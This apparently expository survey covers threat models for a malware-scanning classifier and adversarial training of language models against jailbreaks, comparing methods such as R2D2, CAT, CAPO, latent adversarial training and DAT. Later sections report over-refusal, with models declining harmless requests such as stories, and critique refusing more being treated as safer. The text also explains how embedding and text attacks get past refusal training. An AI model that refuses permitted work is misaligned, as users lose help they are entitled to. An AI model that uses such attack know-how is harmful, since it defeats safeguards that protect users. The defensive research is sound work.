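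On CIFAR-10, PubDef stops 88.6% of attacks from public models and no white-box attacks. The white-box baseline stops 68.8% of attacks from public models and, if it is like the average robust model on the leaderboard, about 53.4% of white-box attacks. By this rough comparison, PubDef stops more attacks overall as long as fewer than about 27% of them are white-box. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders white-box access, although that is a share of systems, not of attacks.

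The weakness in this calculation is that attackers can adapt. If failed transfer attacks lead criminals to steal the parameters or train their own models, PubDef will miss a larger share of attacks. How fast that share rises depends on how much effort and money the switch takes. Someone who only wants to get a spam picture through may not bother, but a bank has to assume that some attackers will.

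Some assumptions about attackers are much safer than others. A malicious program has to run whatever the attacker knows, so a defender can exclude inputs that cannot exist without giving the attacker a new option, provided the exclusions are correct. But an attacker who doesn't know the model can learn it if a developer publishes its parameters, as the Gmail case showed, and an unskilled attacker can use an attack once somebody automates it. Defenders can therefore narrow the perturbation set more confidently than they can assume limits on the attacker's knowledge, and they should keep a second defence ready where the first relies on secrecy.

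### What a deployment specification should contain

To be useful, a threat model must be specific enough that someone can find out if it is wrong. The table gives an invented specification for a service that scans email attachments. A real company would have to replace the figures with its own.

| Item | Assumption | Check after release |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver a working malicious file to a recipient | Examine delivered files that later prove malicious |
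| Access | Attacker has public detectors and knows the general design, but not the parameters | Look for published copies or close relatives of the model |
| Query budget | At most 100 verdicts per attacker, without scores | Count similar files across accounts, not just within one |
| Feasible changes | Any listed edit that leaves the program working | Compare newly found evasions with the list |
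| Cost | Up to $5,000 and two weeks of work per successful file | Pay outside testers that amount to try |

The attacker's goal determines which errors to train against, in this case malicious files classified as harmless. False alarms still matter to users, so the company should measure them as part of clean accuracy.

A statement of the attacker's access has to cover more than the target model's own parameters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is suitably exact about the access in its experiments. The attacker has the parameters and gradients of one or more source models but not those of the target, and sends the target no queries while computing the attack. A company that fine-tunes a public model should also name that model in the statement, because it gives the attacker a much closer copy of the target than an unrelated detector would.

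A query budget should apply to a person or group, since an attacker with 50 accounts has 50 times the per-account limit. Whoever sets the budget should also state whether each query returns a score, a verdict or nothing. The Square Attack needs scores, so it can't be used on a system that returns only verdicts, but some other query-based attacks can.

Publishing the specification can help an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a model can sometimes be less secure if an attacker knows whether it has a defence, because the attacker can then choose a matching source. Most of the advantage comes from learning that a model has no defence. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended sources lowered accuracy by 49 points more on average than the best defended source did, compared with a difference of 4.6 points for defended models. A company could give auditors the full specification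 and publish a shorter one.

Finally, the company should decide in advance which result of each check would make it act. If a new kind of public detector appears, the company can compute attacks on that detector and measure how many get past the scanner. If robust accuracy falls below a set level, it can add the new detector to the training sources and send doubtful files to a slower scanner until the retrained model is ready. The company also has to run these tests on a schedule, because the scanner's records look normal after a successful attack.

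## Language models: the same questions with a different attacker

A classifier fails by choosing the wrong class from a list. The failure that developers of language models most often train against is a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. They teach the model to refuse such requests, and an attacker then looks for a version of the request that the model will answer, known as a *jailbreak*. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the defender's problem as

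$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\bigl[h(x,y)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here x is a harmful request, 𝒜(x) is the set of versions of x that the attacker can write without changing its purpose, and y is an answer that the model π with parameters θ might produce. The function h is 1 if the answer helps with the original request and 0 if it does not. The min-max form is the same as for images, but researchers have not agreed on how to define 𝒜 or h.

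### No limit on the attacker and no answer key

Changing each colour value in an image by at most 8/255 usually leaves its content the same. No similar limit works for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues observe that tests of language models put no limit on how far a request may change, as long as it remains text.

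The defender's aim is different too. An image classifier should give the same answer before and after a small change. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model should instead avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt.

Experimenters who alter an image can reuse the original's correct label, but when they attack a language model, they need a way to judge whether its answer is harmful. Early studies searched the answers for set phrases or asked people to judge them, while most studies now use another language model. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which these model judges were often barely better than guessing. Judging is hard partly because many answers fall between a refusal and real help, as when a model agrees to a request and then gives useless instructions. Some benchmarks also count copying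 protected text as a security failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it.

Judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If an attack really works 2% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers as harmful, the reported rate is about 5%, and most of the recorded successes are false. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimated from their own reading that in some cases most of the successes their judge recorded might be false. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that a different judge made the opposite error, passing harmful answers as safe.

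A low success rate may also just mean that the attack was weak. An attack on an image classifier should always succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the image, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on text often fail even against undefended language models, and human attackers still do better. Adaptive testing, which tailors the attack to the defense, has overturned published claims of robustness for language models, as it did for image classifiers.

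### Training on altered requests

R2D2, from the 2024 benchmark paper *HarmBench*, was the first adversarial training method to make a language model more robust to a range of attacks, according to Xhonneux and colleagues. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y⁺ and a harmful answer y⁻. In the form that Xhonneux and colleagues use, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x+\delta)\Bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]$$

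where δ is the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first term makes the safe answer more probable under attack, the second makes the harmful answer less probable, and the third trains the model on ordinary conversations. Without the third term, a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything.

In R2D2, δ is a change to the text. Text has no gradient to follow from one word to the next, so the search has to try many candidates. Finding one altered request takes 2,570 passes through the model, and one parameter update took about 26 minutes on one graphics processor.

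### Perturbing the numbers inside the model

A language model first converts each piece of text, called a token, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Embeddings have gradients, so Xhonneux and colleagues kept the objective above but let the attacker move each token's embedding by up to epsilon, using a search much like PGD. Their method, CAT, takes 20 passes per example and 3.2 seconds per update.

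A second version, CAPO, drops the ordinary conversations. It measures how much the odds of the safe answer against the harmful one have risen since the start of training:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y^{-}\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \Bigl(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

where θ₀ is the original model. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when the odds have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Going further raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing everything.

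*Latent adversarial training* moves the attack deeper, to the activations that the network computes after the embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it against failures that the developer cannot list in advance. Their attacker has no particular harmful answer in mind and simply makes the desired one less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a target:

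$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i^{+}\bigr), \qquad \delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i^{-}\bigr)$$

The first part of the network, f, turns the request into activations, and the rest, g, turns those into an answer. The attacker looks for the change to the activations that best produces the harmful answer, and the model learns to give the safe one anyway. In practice, the attacker changed activations at four layers at once. Training against attacks without a target gave similar robustness in some tests and much worse robustness in others.

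### Robustness, usefulness and refusals together

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, the conversation score is a rating of open-ended answers, and attack success is the average over three automated attacks on text.

| Model and training | MMLU accuracy | Conversation score (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered | Attack success |
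|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 15.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 31.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 74.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5.0% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 20.0% |

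With 40 requests, each counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the 99% must be a rounding or typing error. The paper also gives two figures for one of the attacks on R2D2, 60% and 40%, and the lower one would bring R2D2's average down to about 13%.

R2D2 has a higher MMLU score than the other Zephyr models but refuses more than half of the harmless requests. The score doesn't reflect these refusals because researchers usually run MMLU without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and R2D2 had learned to refuse mainly in chats. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in chat form, R2D2 refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, so CAT's advantage over R2D2 was much smaller on these ordinary questions than in the table.

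The harmless requests were unusually hard for R2D2 because they were commands written like its harmful training examples. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Sheshadri and colleagues applied R2D2 to Llama-2 and found that the model answered 93.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble harmful ones. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the test requests and the starting model.

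The same study reports one of the smallest drops in performance. On Llama-3-8B, training on refusals alone lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 19.6% to 6.0%. Adding attacks on the embeddings and activations lowered it to 1.8% but took nine times the computation. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The 99.8% may be too high, because a program counted refusals by looking for standard phrases and could have missed evasive answers.

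Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, found a far larger loss of usefulness. They measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older model, adjusting for length, so 50% means equal quality. Each cell gives results for the original model, then for continuous adversarial training (CAT), then for their own variant, ER-CAT. Attack success is the average over six attacks.

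| Model | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

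Mistral lost 75 points here, but less than one point on a ten-point scale in the first table. Besides using different measures, the two studies used different versions of Mistral and different training settings. A win rate also does not separate refusals from poor answers. Still, a developer who looked only at exam scores would miss a loss that users would notice at once.

### Refusing more is not the same as being safer

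*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes over-refusal as refusal that spreads from harmful prompts to harmless ones. In *CHASE* (2026), a model trained against an attacker that learns from its own successes refused more than 70% of safe prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or involved games and stories. It answered over 60% of safe prompts in factual categories. *CHASE* presents these refusals as a strength, because jailbreaks often use fictional settings. That explains the pattern, but the refusals also deny help to people with harmless requests, such as a novelist writing a crime scene.

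Models that refuse more harmless requests do not reliably comply with fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between the share of harmless requests refused, which ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and the share of harmful requests answered (r = −0.032). The model that refused most often, Airavata, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests.

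A trade-off could still exist within one model, because the 21 models differ in their data, design and training, just as the newest robust image classifiers differ from the first ones. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied only the training settings of one small model, its versions ranged from robust but useless to slightly more useful than the original and less robust. But the audit suggests that many developers could reduce false refusals without making their models less safe.

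### From internal changes to text

Someone who uses a model through a website can type text but cannot edit the model's embeddings. Text attacks may also add words, which the embedding attack used in training never does, so they fall outside its perturbation set. Asking whether robustness carries over to text attacks is like asking whether training against pixel changes helps against fog.

Both tables show that much of it does. In a control experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on two models without any attack, and the success rate of one text attack changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request in 40. The robustness therefore came from the perturbations, not from extra training on refusals.

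They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to a text attack, and suggest using the embedding test as a proxy because it takes less compute. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because its p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, and all four are versions of the same small model.

Fu and Wang give a theoretical reason for the carry-over. They studied a simplified transformer, without the usual non-linear steps, that reads N solved examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. It trains on changes of size epsilon to the embeddings, and an attacker then changes M of the examples themselves by up to ρ. They proved that the resulting error is at most

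$$C_1\,\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} + C_2$$

where the σ values describe how much the embedding step stretches its input in each direction, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the σ values stay fixed, a larger epsilon in training lowers this ceiling for attacks on the input. But training can change the σ values too, and a lower ceiling doesn't prove a lower error. The theorem makes the carry-over plausible without predicting its size in a real language model.

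ER-CAT adds a penalty, based on the theorem, that keeps the σ values close together. Its higher win rates on Vicuna and Mistral may simply come from the lower weight Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss (0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT), since that change alone could preserve usefulness. Varying the weight of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1 had no consistent effect.

Hu and colleagues point out that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone rewords or translates a request. They distinguish two sources of error, of which embedding attacks address only the first: the search may miss the worst change near a training request, or the training set may contain no request like the one a user sends.

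Their method, DAT, uses a text generator to write many varied requests for each harmful answer, then runs CAT on those requests. They proved that if the generated requests differ from real ones by at most η on average, the loss measured on them is within 2Mη of the true loss. Here η ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and M is the largest possible size of the loss. Nobody can measure η for everything people might write, so the theorem justifies the approach but doesn't guarantee a level of safety. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, MixAT, which adds some text attacks to CAT and takes about as long to run.

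### Learning to stop partway through an answer

Training on more varied requests does not help if the model learns only how to begin a refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that a DAT-trained model often failed to refuse once its answer had started to comply. They proved that a loss computed only along fixed example answers need not determine how a model continues from any other beginning. Two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers from a harmful start and the other never does. The proof treats each possible beginning separately, but a real network shares parameters between them, so the proof does not establish what a trained model will do.

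Their own method has the model write an answer to the attacked request. A frozen copy of the model, which sees the original request and, if necessary, an added instruction to refuse it, then rates every possible next token along that answer. Training reduces the divergence

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

between the model's probabilities p and the copy's probabilities q. Suppose that at some point the model would continue a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and turn back with probability 0.1, while the copy gives 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is about 2.4. If the model shifts to 0.1 and 0.9, it falls to about 0.02. The model thus learns what to do at the points its own answers reach. A similar term on harmless conversations keeps its other behaviour close to the original.

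Akhondzadeh and colleagues report fewer successful attacks than with DAT on two models and little loss of multiple-choice accuracy, but they found that the models still refused some harmless requests. The method leaves out requests that the frozen copy would answer, and it relies on an automated judge to choose which answers to train on.

Xhonneux, Sheshadri, Hu, Fu and their colleagues trained open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, all released before 2025, so it is uncertain how well their methods work on the largest current models.

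### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn and colleagues think the field tries to measure too much at once. A typical test combines a wide range of harms, an attack that optimises a stand-in for harm, and a judge whose behaviour may change with the next software update. When the result improves, nobody can be sure which part caused the improvement. They propose that some studies isolate smaller problems.

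One proposal is to test a single behaviour that is easy to recognise, such as using slurs when told to, because a program can detect slurs far more reliably than a judge can detect harm in general. Another proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find one is weak. This would restore the check that image researchers get from removing the size limit. Schwinn and colleagues also call for public leaderboards and for companies to keep fixed versions of their models available to researchers.

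They defend white-box testing on similar grounds. It is an accurate measurement, and it fits their view that academic work on robustness should mainly produce insights that improve models in the long run. They do not claim that deployed products typically face white-box attackers, and they describe tests that perturb a model's internal activations as mostly a development tool.

Schwinn and colleagues also discuss two objections to their proposal. The first is that a real attacker has to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and that people discovered simple rewording works by experimenting with whole requests, which a narrow benchmark might never have included. The second is that models may improve so quickly that solutions to small problems soon become obsolete. The first objection is serious, but it applies only to relying on simple tests alone, which Schwinn and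 colleagues do not recommend. A hidden-key test can show whether an attack is strong enough to be worth using, and a broader test can then show whether a defence protects against the requests people send.

### Classifiers around the model

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add separate classifiers, one for requests and another for answers. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for this approach, including those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). They explain that it suits language better than images because a language model's answer has content that a second model can check, however the attacker worded the request. An image classifier outputs only a label, and earlier detectors, which had to spot tiny changes to pixels, mostly failed.

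Retraining can make every answer worse, as the win rates above show, whereas a classifier affects only the conversations it blocks. It reduces usefulness mainly through false refusals, and the rate of these has to be very low when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. A second classifier with the same error rate could nearly double the false refusals, and would catch few additional attacks if the same wording fooled both.

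Classifiers also cost money on every request, while a company pays for retraining once per version of the model. If an answer costs $0.002 to produce and the classifiers add 10%, running them on 500 million answers costs the same as $100,000 of retraining. But a company can update a classifier without retraining the main model when somebody finds a new jailbreak. The classifier is itself vulnerable to adversarial examples, so its developer faces the original problem with two classes, where false refusals are part of the loss of clean accuracy.

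Classifiers offer little protection when a company publishes its model's parameters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifiers. The effects of retraining remain in the downloaded model, but an attacker can change the embeddings directly. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on such changes, the attack broke every model they tested, including the adversarially trained ones.
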